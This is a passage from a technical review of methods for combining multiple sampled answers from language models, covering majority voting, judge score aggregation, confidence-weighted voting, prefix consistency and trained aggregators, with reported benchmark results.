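The model may not always compare the samples carefully. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) shows two responses to such a prompt. The model checked the answers to a GSM8K question step by step, but for a programming problem it named a program without comparing any of the candidates. Two examples can't show how often the model skips the comparison.

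Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, avoid the long prompt. They add trained tokens that produce a numerical summary of each response, then use these summaries to find the most typical response. On average, the method did better than ordinary voting and Universal Self-Consistency across six sets of short-answer questions and five of long-answer questions. It added at most 0.9% to the running time.

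Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, retested Universal Self-Consistency with small open models and four samples per question. Its accuracy differed from that of an ordinary vote by +0.9 points on GSM8K, +0.4 on MATH-500 and −1.9 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian entrance exam. None of these was a statistically significant improvement. Always choosing the best of the four answers would have beaten the vote by 6, 12 and 18 points respectively, so a better selection method could have raised accuracy considerably.

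A model then examined the reasoning behind each different answer. Accuracy rose by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points over the vote when a stronger model did this with a structured checklist, but fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points when each model used the same checklist on its own answers. The stronger model gained even more when it could judge the answers freely, so the checklist itself was not an advantage.

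Half of the questions were altered versions that the stronger model had already answered correctly while the researchers built the test, which could have exaggerated its advantage. On the original questions alone, the checklist gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points, which is less than on the full set for GSM8K and JEEBench but more for MATH-500. Someone with access to the stronger model could also use it to answer the questions directly.

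### Ratings and numerical estimates

When small errors matter less than large ones, the mean or median of the sampled ratings should be a better estimate than the most common rating. Lukasik and colleagues tested this with 16 samples from each of three PaLM 2 models. The tasks included rating the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5 and predicting the star rating of an Amazon review.

Taking the mean or median improved only slightly on greedy decoding. For the largest model, the mean reduced the root mean squared error on sentence similarity from 0.628 to 0.610, and the median reduced the average error on reviews from 0.294 to 0.291 stars. Both rules beat returning the most probable of the 16 samples by much more, but that baseline isn't a vote because it ignores how often each rating occurs.

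The gains are larger when a model scores other models' answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score pairs of answers from 1 to 9, then checked whether the answer that people preferred got the higher score. They used the model's probabilities for all nine scores, so they didn't need to sample. The table gives accuracy when the model scored each answer separately and wrote no reasoning first. In this setting, a large vote would return the most probable score.

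| Model and benchmark | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 84.6% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 73.9% | 81.5% |

Most of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most probable scores for the two answers were equal in 17% of pairs, and each tie counts as half a correct answer. Comparing the mean scores instead gave the right answer in 72% of those pairs. This adds about 3.7 points across the whole benchmark, nearly all of the difference between 84.0% and 88.0%. The median gains less because it is also a whole number and often ties.

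Models were often less accurate when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. With Llama 3.1 8B, taking the mean of the score distribution gave 79.3% accuracy on RewardBench without reasoning and 72.7% with it. After writing one chain, the model put most of its probability on a single score, so the mean carried less information about which of two close responses was better. Wang, Zhang and Choi used one greedy chain per judgment, and averaging over several sampled chains might restore some of that information.

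The mean also did better than the mode in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which combined scores from differently worded versions of the same prompt. On three datasets, the mode correlated with human scores at 0.44 to 0.47, and the mean at 0.54 to 0.55. Using only scores with more than 50% agreement raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63, but that rule gives no score when agreement is lower, so it probably covers easier cases.

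*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, takes the median of three judges' scores to protect against one unusual judge. If two judges find that an answer meets a requirement and the third disagrees, their scores are 1, 1 and 0. The median is 1, the same result as a majority vote, while the mean is 0.67, which matches no judge's decision. The median is therefore more useful for settling a yes-or-no decision, though the mean is better for recording slight preferences.

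Many researchers choose a rule for combining answers based on the type of question, without testing the alternatives. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses a plurality vote for categories and the median for rating scales in a security survey. *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025) also prefers the median for ordered labels, because a vote ignores their order. *AGORA* (2026) gives more weight to reliable judges.

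Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments makes the result more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote of about three verdicts matched a majority vote of 50 verdicts 90% of the time, and a vote of 11 matched it 95% of the time.

### Long documents

Voting can't recover information that most of the samples overlook. Byerly and Khashabi (2026) tested this on long texts in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and six Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared one greedy output with one chosen from eight samples at a temperature of 1.0. Their seven main tasks included summaries, questions about stories and research papers, and questions that require facts from several documents. Average text length ranged from about 3,600 to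 18,400 words.

Only three of the 56 combinations of model and task improved significantly. GPT-4o's score on questions about research papers rose from 48.2 to 51.5. GPT-4o-mini's score on questions that require several documents rose from 33.3 to 36.1, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 20.9 to 25.5. But Llama 3.1 8B's score on the research papers fell from 47.1 to 32.0, a drop that Byerly and Khashabi attribute to the model's failure to follow instructions.

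On six of the seven tasks, GPT-4o read the eight samples and chose the one it considered best. Only QuALITY, a set of 2,086 multiple-choice questions about texts of about 5,200 words, used voting in the strict sense, which counts answers. On QuALITY, voting was significantly worse than greedy decoding for at least three of the eight models and significantly better for none. Llama 3.1 8B lost roughly six points, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B each lost about one.

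The baseline may also explain part of the decline. Samples at a temperature of 1.0 are often less accurate than a greedy output, and choosing among eight of them may not make up for the lost accuracy. Comparing the chosen output with a single sample at the same temperature would show whether choosing helped or hurt.

To look for a cause, Byerly and Khashabi gave models 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and put that document at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. With 30 documents, Qwen2.5-7B was about 15 points less accurate when the answer was in the middle than when it was at either end. In another test, models had to identify the right document, and their accuracy fell steadily as it moved towards the end. When it was the last of 30, in nearly 60% of cases none of the eight samples identified it.

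This is good evidence that the samples share a position bias. In one example, seven of the eight samples relied on the first document even though the answer was in the last. Drawing 16 samples instead of eight improved question answering by less than one point and made document identification worse.

The bias doesn't explain why choosing among samples reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on document identification by 20 to 25 points when the right document came early. Models identified early documents most reliably, so a vote should have helped there. The high temperature or GPT-4o's choices may have caused some of this loss. Byerly and Khashabi suggest searching for relevant passages first, so that the model can vote on shorter texts.

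### Factual questions and forecasts

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting on facts, common sense and forecasts. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and four sets of questions with two possible answers:

- BoolQ: 100 factual questions
- Com2Sense: 100 questions about whether a situation makes sense
- Humanity's Last Exam: 35 expert-level yes-or-no questions
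- Predict-the-Future: 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended.

The researchers drew 25 samples per question from each of five models, and also pooled them to get 125 votes per question. They compared five rules, including taking an ordinary majority vote, choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence, weighting votes by confidence, and weighting each vote by how popular the model expected the answer to be.

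The fifth rule, Surprisingly Popular, chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% wrongly answer "yes" and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know the answer is "no", but expect 80% to answer "yes". On average, the voters predict 92% for "yes" and 8% for "no". Since "no" actually gets 20%, the rule chooses it.

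No rule was consistently better than a single sample. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one sample and for a majority vote over 25 samples on two of the benchmarks.

| Model | BoolQ, one sample | BoolQ, vote | Humanity's Last Exam, one sample | Humanity's Last Exam, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 | 61.0 | 27.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0 | 79.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
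| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1 | 80.0 | 11.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 | 77.0 | 28.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 | 69.9 | 21.4 | 20.2 |

On the forecasting questions, every rule did about as well as guessing. On Humanity's Last Exam, all five models did much worse than guessing, and the opposite of the Surprisingly Popular answer was right 80% of the time. The exam's creators removed questions that leading models answered correctly, so the remaining yes-or-no questions are likely to be ones on which models share a mistake.

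The sets are also small. With 100 questions, the margin of error for each vote is about eight to ten points, so the experiment could easily miss a gain of a few points. It is still good evidence that voting gives no large, dependable improvement on such questions.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree even when there is no right answer. They gave the models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and had them choose A, B, C or D for each. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. The measure adjusts for how often each model picks each letter, so a general preference for A can't explain the agreement. The models may have reacted to the same features of a string, such as a capital B. Models can therefore agree for reasons other than shared knowledge, though the test doesn't show how much those reasons affect answers to real questions.

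Denisov-Blanch and colleagues contrast these results with results in mathematics, using 128 problems each from MATH and AIME and 200 samples per problem. The most common answer was wrong on 4% to 26% of the MATH problems, depending on the model, and on 4% to 76% of the AIME problems. When the most common answer to a MATH problem was wrong, it made up 65% to 87% of the wrong samples, so even in mathematics the errors were far from random.

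They argue that combining samples works in mathematics because a verifier can remove wrong answers, but Wang and colleagues' original gains there came from voting without a verifier. A simpler explanation is that the most common answer was right on at least 74% of the MATH problems.

The choice of questions may also have made voting look worse. With only two options, all the wrong votes go to the same answer instead of being spread over several. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues nevertheless describe two-option questions as the most favourable case for voting, because the votes are easy to count. Their main prompt also told the models to answer with just "yes" or "no", so the models did not write out the varied chains of thought that self-consistency depends on.

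All five models were open, so the results may not apply to the strongest closed models, which may answer more of the questions correctly. But a more accurate model would probably also do better with one sample, so it wouldn't necessarily gain more from voting.

Combining models can also help without a verifier. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models labelled texts that people had also labelled. A vote across the models agreed with individual people 0.07 more than the average single model did, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The standard in this task is the typical human judgment, so a typical answer is more likely to be right than on a question about an obscure fact.

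Ai and colleagues also found gains from pooling models with suitable weights. Across 15 groups of models on the ARMMAN dataset, their best rules were about 1 to 3.5 points more accurate than a majority vote. The Surprisingly Popular rule did worse than the majority vote in all 15 groups, which supports Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' doubts about it.

### Groups of agents and ranked ballots

Agents in a multi-agent debate can choose an answer by voting, or keep discussing until enough of them agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared these options using Llama 3 8B on six datasets. Its four voting rules let agents choose one answer, rank the answers, divide points among the answers, or approve several. Its three consensus rules required a majority, a larger majority, or unanimity.

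Consensus did better than voting on the three sets of knowledge questions, by an average of 2.3 points on MMLU, 4.9 on MMLU-Pro and 1.3 on GPQA. Voting did better on the reasoning tasks, perhaps because it let the agents explore different lines of reasoning. Debate was more accurate overall than a single chain of thought, though it used more computation.

*L-MAD* (2026), a study of debates about legal questions, found that consensus generally worked better for models with at least 30 billion parameters and voting for models with 8 billion. It attributes the difference to smaller models accepting the dominant view too easily, even when the reasoning behind it was wrong. With voting, one agent's mistake is less likely to spread to the others.

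Ranked ballots can also replace the plurality vote in self-consistency. Each chain then lists several answers in order of preference. Suppose that nine chains rank three answers to the question about Henry's bicycle trip, where 25 is correct:

| Number of chains | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| 3 | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| 2 | 35 | 25 | 40 |

A plurality vote returns 40. Three ranked rules all return 25:

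- Instant-runoff voting removes the answer with the fewest first choices, 35, and transfers its two votes to 25, which then wins by five votes to four.
- A Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. The totals are 12 for 25, 8 for 40 and 7 for 35.
- Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 for a first choice, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third, then averages the scores. The averages are 0.67 for 25, 0.63 for 40 and 0.54 for 35.

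According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), experiments with these three rules have found modest gains over plurality voting. Second choices can help when the correct answer is a close runner-up in many chains, but not if most chains put the same wrong answer first or if the model lists its other choices almost at random.

The table lists the rules that did best on each kind of task.

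| Task | Problem for a plurality vote | Rule that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | Correct equations are rare and take many forms | Checking each equation |
| Programs | Programs that do the same thing have different text | Running tests or comparing outputs |
| Free text | Samples rarely match | Having a model choose the most consistent text |
| Ratings | Near misses have value, and ties are common | Mean or median |
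| Long documents | Samples overlook the same passages | None in these tests |
| Factual questions and forecasts | Models often share a wrong answer | None consistently |
| Debates between agents | Agents may need to share knowledge | Consensus on knowledge questions, but not on reasoning |

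## When the most common answer is wrong, and whether any signal shows it

Benchmark averages don't show how often the most common answer is wrong, because they combine the questions on which voting hurts with those on which it helps. Researchers need records of many samples for each question to separate the two.

### Records with hundreds of samples per question

Bay and Yearick reanalysed two sets of samples that other researchers had released. Beeching and colleagues drew 256 samples from a one-billion-parameter Llama model for each question in MATH-500. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per question on GSM8K and MATH for their 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys*. The table shows the accuracy of one sample, the level at which voting stopped improving, and coverage.

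| Questions and model | Samples per question | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama 3.2 1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 27% | – | 98% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 10,000 | 48% | – | 98% |

The table has no voting results for MATH because the parser that Bay and Yearick used on those records could read only numbers, not expressions.

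On MATH-500, the small model found the correct answer at least once for 88% of the questions, but the vote selected it for only 45%, a gap of 43 points. The vote had nearly reached its final accuracy after 64 of the 256 samples. On GSM8K, the gap was 13 points for the 8B model and three for the 70B model.

Better selection probably could not close these gaps completely. In 10,000 attempts, a chain with faulty reasoning can reach the right whole number by luck, and a good judge of reasoning would have no grounds to choose it.

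The plurality vote scored 45% on MATH-500, much higher than Condorcet's theorem would suggest. The correct answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of the questions, so a rule requiring a strict majority could have been right on no more than 20%. On another 25%, the correct answer had less than half of the samples but was still the most common. This can happen when the wrong answers are scattered. On a typical question, the samples were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 13 answers.

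The records also show that repeated sampling adds little precision to a benchmark score. Extra samples of one question give no information about the others. Bay and Yearick estimate that sampling every GSM8K question 10,000 times measures the 8B model's average accuracy about as precisely as asking twice as many different questions once each.

### How voting can hurt most questions but raise the average

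In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured the effect of voting on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. The study used 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the expected accuracy of a vote over 64 samples with the accuracy of one sample.

Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet Qwen's average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, and Llama's rose from 27.3% to 31.3%.

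Both results can be true because the gains are larger than the losses. Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them, the model gives the correct answer 15% of the time and one particular wrong answer more often. On the other four, it gives the correct answer 60% of the time. A single sample scores 33% on average. A large vote scores almost 0% on the six questions and almost 100% on the four, so it averages about 40%. Voting lowers accuracy by about 15 points on each of the six questions but raises it by about 40 points on each of the other four.

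On a four-option question, voting over many samples can lower accuracy by at most 50 points, because if a model is right more than half the time, its most common answer is correct. Voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points if the correct answer leads with slightly more than 25% of the samples. The largest changes Bahuguna measured were close to these limits, with losses of 47 and 46 points for the two models and gains of 66 and 70.

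The average is the better measure for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible, because the share of questions harmed counts a fall from 5% to 0% the same as a fall from 45% to 0%. That share is more useful for indicating how often the most common answer is wrong.

To avoid finding a pattern just by searching for one, Bahuguna drew the hypotheses from 47 of the questions and recorded the predictions before analysing the other 151. One prediction was that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of those 151 questions. It did so on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Qwen's average accuracy on the 151 questions was 31.8% with both one sample and 64, so its gain on the full set came from the 47 earlier questions, which were easier.

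The results are weaker evidence about stronger models. Llama's accuracy with one sample was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. If a model chose its favourite option on each question without any knowledge, the favourite would be wrong about 75% of the time, so a rate of 65.7% is not surprising. Neither model had training in long reasoning. Bahuguna tried to add three reasoning models but could not get usable results from online services on a small budget.

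In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-8B, a reasoning model of similar size, on the same benchmark. It scored 62.8% with one sample and 72.5% with a vote over 512 samples. A vote that large nearly always finds the model's most common answer, so that answer was probably wrong on only about 28% of the questions. Voting can lower accuracy only on those questions, so it hurt far fewer questions than in Bahuguna's tests.

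### Whether agreement shows that a vote is right

If users could tell when the most common answer was wrong, they could ask a stronger model or a person instead. The most obvious signal is the share of chains that agree, because measuring it takes no extra computation. Wang and colleagues expected correct chains to reach the same answer more often than wrong ones do, even when their reasoning differs. On GSM8K, they found that the vote was right more often when more of the chains agreed.

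Agreement was a much weaker signal on GPQA Diamond. The table groups Bahuguna's questions by the share of samples that gave the most common answer.

| Share of samples that agree | Qwen, questions | Qwen, vote correct | Llama, questions | Llama, vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

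For Qwen, agreement still helped predict whether the vote was right. The vote was right on 52.5% of the questions with the most agreement and on about 30% of the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But almost half of the high-agreement answers were wrong. For Llama, agreement gave no useful information. The vote was right on ten of the 35 questions with the most agreement, slightly below its rate on the others, but with so few questions the drop could easily be due to chance.

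Bahuguna does not identify the cause. Part of it is probably that each GPQA Diamond question has only three wrong options, which its writers designed to be plausible, so wrong votes collect on one answer more easily than they do on GSM8K.

Stronger models can also be consistently wrong. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several wordings. The models answered about nine in ten correctly, but 60% of their errors, or roughly six per 100 questions, had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. High agreement could still suggest a correct answer in such a test, since most answers were right, but flagging answers that scored below 0.8 would have caught only 40% of the errors.

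Bahuguna also tested a rule, or gate, that uses agreement to decide how many samples to take. It draws eight samples and returns the most common answer if at least 75% of them agree. Otherwise, it votes over 64 samples. The gate scored 36.8% with Qwen and 31.2% with Llama, almost the same as always voting over 64, but used 37% and 29% fewer samples, respectively.

This gate had little chance of raising accuracy. If six of the first eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer, and otherwise the gate takes the full vote. It therefore works as a stopping rule, like Adaptive-Consistency, and its failure to raise accuracy is not separate evidence against using agreement to flag wrong answers.

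### Why confident tokens do not expose a wrong chain

A model's token probabilities might help identify wrong answers that the vote count does not. Bahuguna first tried entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Bahuguna's entropy gate returned the most common of four answers if the average entropy of their chains was low, and otherwise the most common of 64. On the 151 later questions, its accuracy was within 0.1 points of that of the full 64-answer vote for both models.

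The average entropy of a chain mostly reflects its wording. Qwen's chains had about 602 tokens, only one of which was the letter of the chosen option. In a sample of 2,560 chains, the average entropy was 0.2232 over all tokens, 0.2237 without the answer letter, and 0.0536 at the answer letter alone. A chain could therefore get a high score for using predictable phrases, regardless of its answer.

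Bahuguna next compared the probability of the chosen letter with that of the best alternative. This also failed, because by the time the model wrote the letter, that letter was almost always far more probable than any other. The test used only samples that disagreed with the most common answer, drawn from 69 questions that no earlier analysis had examined. In the median dissenting sample for a typical question, the chosen letter was at least 780 million times as probable as the next option.

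This is probably because the chain has already determined the answer by then, and the uncertainty is in which chain the model writes. If the model has just written 60 − 20 = 40 in a chain about Henry's bicycle trip, it will give 40 a probability close to 1 after "The answer is", even though the calculation leaves out the second stop.

When Bahuguna pooled all the questions, the probability of the answer letter gave some information about whether a sample was correct. The chosen letter was more than 22,000 times as probable as the next option in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of wrong ones. But when Bahuguna compared correct and wrong samples of the same question, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included zero (−5.0 to +2.1).

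A signal that is higher on easy questions can help decide which questions to send to a person. To improve a vote, a signal must separate correct from wrong chains on the same question, because a vote never compares chains from different questions. Many published measures of confidence mix comparisons within and across questions, so a good overall score doesn't show that a signal can improve a vote. Bahuguna credits this distinction to Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025).

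### What each correction adds to the count

Several methods try to recover a correct answer that has lost the vote. They add different kinds of information.

| Method | What it adds to the vote count | Where it has helped |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted voting | The model's token probabilities | Competition mathematics, when only the most confident chains vote |
| Prefix consistency | New endings written by the same model | Competition mathematics and hard science questions |
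| Weights from agreement between models | Other models' answers to many questions | Multiple-choice questions, preferences and a health programme |
| Trained ranking model | Patterns learned from known answers | Factual questions |
| Trained aggregator | The written solutions, and training on known answers | Competition mathematics |
| Trained judge or classifier for debates | The written arguments, and training on known answers | Mathematics and general knowledge |

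Confidence-weighted voting and prefix consistency only reweight one model's votes, using more data from that model. The other methods use outside information, either from other models or from questions with known answers.

### Confidence-weighted voting

Wang and colleagues gained almost nothing from weighting chains by their normalized probability, and took this as a sign that the model could not distinguish its correct solutions from its wrong ones. Fu and colleagues argue that an average over a whole chain hides short stretches where the reasoning breaks down. Their method, DeepConf, can score part of a chain instead:

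1. Sample many chains. The main experiments used 512 per question.
2. Give each token a confidence of −(1/k) Σ log P(j), where the sum runs over the k most probable tokens at that position.
3. Average the confidence over the last 2,048 tokens of each chain. Another version averages the least confident 10% of all stretches in the chain.
4. Keep only the most confident chains, either the top 10% or the top 90%.
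5. Add up the confidence scores behind each answer and return the answer with the highest total.

The token formula gives a high score when one token is far more probable than the rest. With k = 5, probabilities of 0.96 for one token and 0.01 for each of the other four give a confidence of 3.7, while five probabilities of 0.2 give 1.6.

The table shows some of the results in percent. In the "weighted" column, all 512 chains vote, each weighted by its average confidence. In the last column, only the top 10% vote, ranked by the confidence of their last 2,048 tokens. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

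| Model and test | Plain vote | Weighted | Top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA Diamond | 72.5 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 72.2 | 72.3 | 72.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
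| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting alone changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in each of the 14 combinations of model and test. The gains came from removing 90% of the chains, which raised accuracy in 11 combinations and lowered it in three. AIME and HMMT have 30 questions each, so the largest gain, 14.3 points, is about four questions.

Removing most of the chains is risky because a model can be most confident when it is wrong. Fu and colleagues attribute accuracy losses, such as GPT-OSS-120B's on HMMT, to this overconfidence, and they recommend keeping 90% of chains as the safer option. The choice of score also matters. On GPQA Diamond, ranking chains by their least confident stretches and keeping the top 10% lowered accuracy by about two points for both models tested.

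The method also needs many chains before filtering. Keeping 10% of them leaves about 51 chains to vote if there were 512, but only about 13 if there were 128. With 128 chains per question, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that DeepConf's scores hardly changed the result of the vote unless the filter removed 90% of the chains, and that this strict filter worked less well than in the original experiments.

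DeepConf can also reduce computation by stopping low-confidence chains early. It generates 16 complete chains for a question and uses them to set a minimum confidence. It stops any new chain that falls below this level, and ends the vote when one answer has 95% of the weight. On four mathematics tests, the strict setting used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 complete chains, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +7.8 points. For DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2025, the total fell from 401 million tokens to 124 million. Some of the reduction comes from ending the vote early, which a plain vote could also do.

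### Prefix consistency

Iwase and colleagues have the model rewrite the last quarter of each chain, and they give more weight to answers that reappear. In their most strongly weighted version, an answer gets one point if both endings of a chain give it, and one eighth of a point if only one ending does.

Suppose five chains for Henry's question end in 40 and three end in the correct answer, 25. After the rewrite, only one of the five chains repeats 40, and the other four end in 35, 45, 20 and 25. Two of the three correct chains repeat 25, and the third changes to 40.

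- The answer 40 gets one point for the repeated answer and five eighths for its single appearances, a total of 1.625.
- The answer 25 gets two points for the repeated answers and two eighths for its single appearances, a total of 2.25.

The correct answer therefore wins, although it lost the original vote by three to five.

Iwase and colleagues prove when this happens for questions with two possible answers. If a chain's two endings disagree, each answer gets the same fraction of a point, so only chains that repeat their answer affect the result. Let π be the share of chains that are correct at first, r_C the rate at which correct answers reappear, and r_W the rate at which wrong ones do. With enough chains, the correct answer wins if π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W, which is equivalent to π > r_W ÷ (r_C + r_W).

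On hard science questions, GPT-OSS-120B's correct answers reappeared 66% of the time and its wrong ones 22%. At those rates, a correct answer could win with just over 25% of the chains, while a plain vote between two answers requires more than 50%. The 25% threshold is probably too low for questions that the model seldom got right, because correct answers reappeared less often on those, though still more often than wrong ones.

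Iwase and colleagues also tested whether each signal could tell correct chains from wrong ones on the same question. They calculated the chance that a correct chain scores higher than a wrong one, which is 50% for a useless signal. For prefix consistency, the chance was between 54% and 80%, and it was the best signal in 15 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. For DeepConf's score for the end of a chain, the chance reached 75.5% in one case but was only 35% to 42% with Ministral3-14B, where wrong chains usually got higher confidence scores than correct ones.

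In the two best cases, prefix consistency came within 1% of the plain vote's total gain using about one twentieth of the tokens. It helped least where a single chain was already nearly as accurate as a vote. On AIME 2025, for example, Nemotron3-30B scored 90.2% with one chain and 96.7% with a large vote. Prefix consistency needed more tokens than the plain vote there, while Adaptive-Consistency needed about a fifth as many.

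All five models were reasoning models, so it is unclear whether the method would have helped the two small models in Bahuguna's study. The method also cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because a wrong answer repeated in every rewritten ending gets full weight.

### Weights from agreement between models

Ai and colleagues' formula for weighting different models requires knowing each model's accuracy, which normally means testing it on questions with known answers. They instead estimate accuracy from how often the models agree.

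The calculation is simplest with two possible answers, where two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are x and y, their agreement rate is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). This can be rearranged as 2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2x − 1)(2y − 1).

Suppose that on a large set of questions, models A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%. The left side of the equation is then 0.48 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.12 for B and C. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64, which is the square of 2x − 1 for A. So 2x − 1 is 0.8, and A's accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for B and 60% for C, without knowing any of the correct answers. Ai and colleagues fit the accuracies to all the agreement rates at once, which also works with more models and more options.

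The formula from their theory then gives weights of 2.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. A's weight is greater than the other two combined, so the best rule in this example is to follow A.

The table shows results for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 voting together. In UltraFeedback, the models predict which of two responses is preferred. In ARMMAN, they predict which women will drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers.

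| Task | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The weighted vote beat a plain vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points, but on MMLU the best single model did better than the weighted vote. Across 16 combinations of models on the three tasks, the weighted vote beat the plain vote in nearly every case, by up to 14 points when some models were much weaker than others.

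Ai and colleagues also selected the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The plain vote scored 17.2% on these questions and the weighted vote 24.8%. The correct answer could at best tie two to two, so the weights probably helped mainly by breaking ties in favour of the more accurate models.

Shared mistakes are the main weakness of this approach. If A and B make the same errors, they agree more often, and the calculation overestimates their accuracy. Ai and colleagues still found gains of 0.7 to 2.2 points when they used eight models, including pairs from the same company. But the method can't correct the votes of a single model, whose samples all get the same weight.

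### Training a model to recover minority answers

A model that reads the solutions can use more information than the vote count. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained AggLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to read eight solutions to a problem and write a final one. In the prompt, AggLM is told that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct, and is instructed to correct mistakes and combine useful ideas.

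The training used about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, Zhao and colleagues sampled 128 solutions and divided them into 16 sets of eight. They called a set hard if its most common answer was wrong and easy otherwise. The model earned a reward only when its final answer was correct.

AggLM's accuracy depended on the mix of easy and hard sets in its training data. It scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 when Zhao and colleagues trained it on all the hard sets and half as many easy ones. It scored 46.1% with only hard sets and 46.7% with all the easy ones included, not much better than the 44.9% it scored before training. The model rarely gets a reward when it trains only on hard sets, and with too many easy ones it can get most of its rewards by following the majority.

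The table gives accuracy in percent for solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, the model that AggLM started from.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Vote over eight | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Same aggregation prompt, no training | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| AggLM | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| At least one of eight correct | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

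AggLM beat the vote by three to five points. With solutions by the stronger Qwen3-8B, its gains ranged from 0.8 points on AIME 2024 to 8.4 on HMMT 2024. AggLM improved results most on problems where the most common answer had few votes. When most solutions agreed, it did about as well as the vote.

The extra training data alone does not explain these gains. Zhao and colleagues also used the same problems to train the model that writes the solutions. Its accuracy rose by at most about five points on one test, fell on another, and stayed far below AggLM's.

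AggLM generated 3,000 to 3,800 tokens per problem, about a third as many as a single solution. This count excludes the eight solutions it received as input. On three of the four tests, AggLM did better with eight solutions than voting did with 16.
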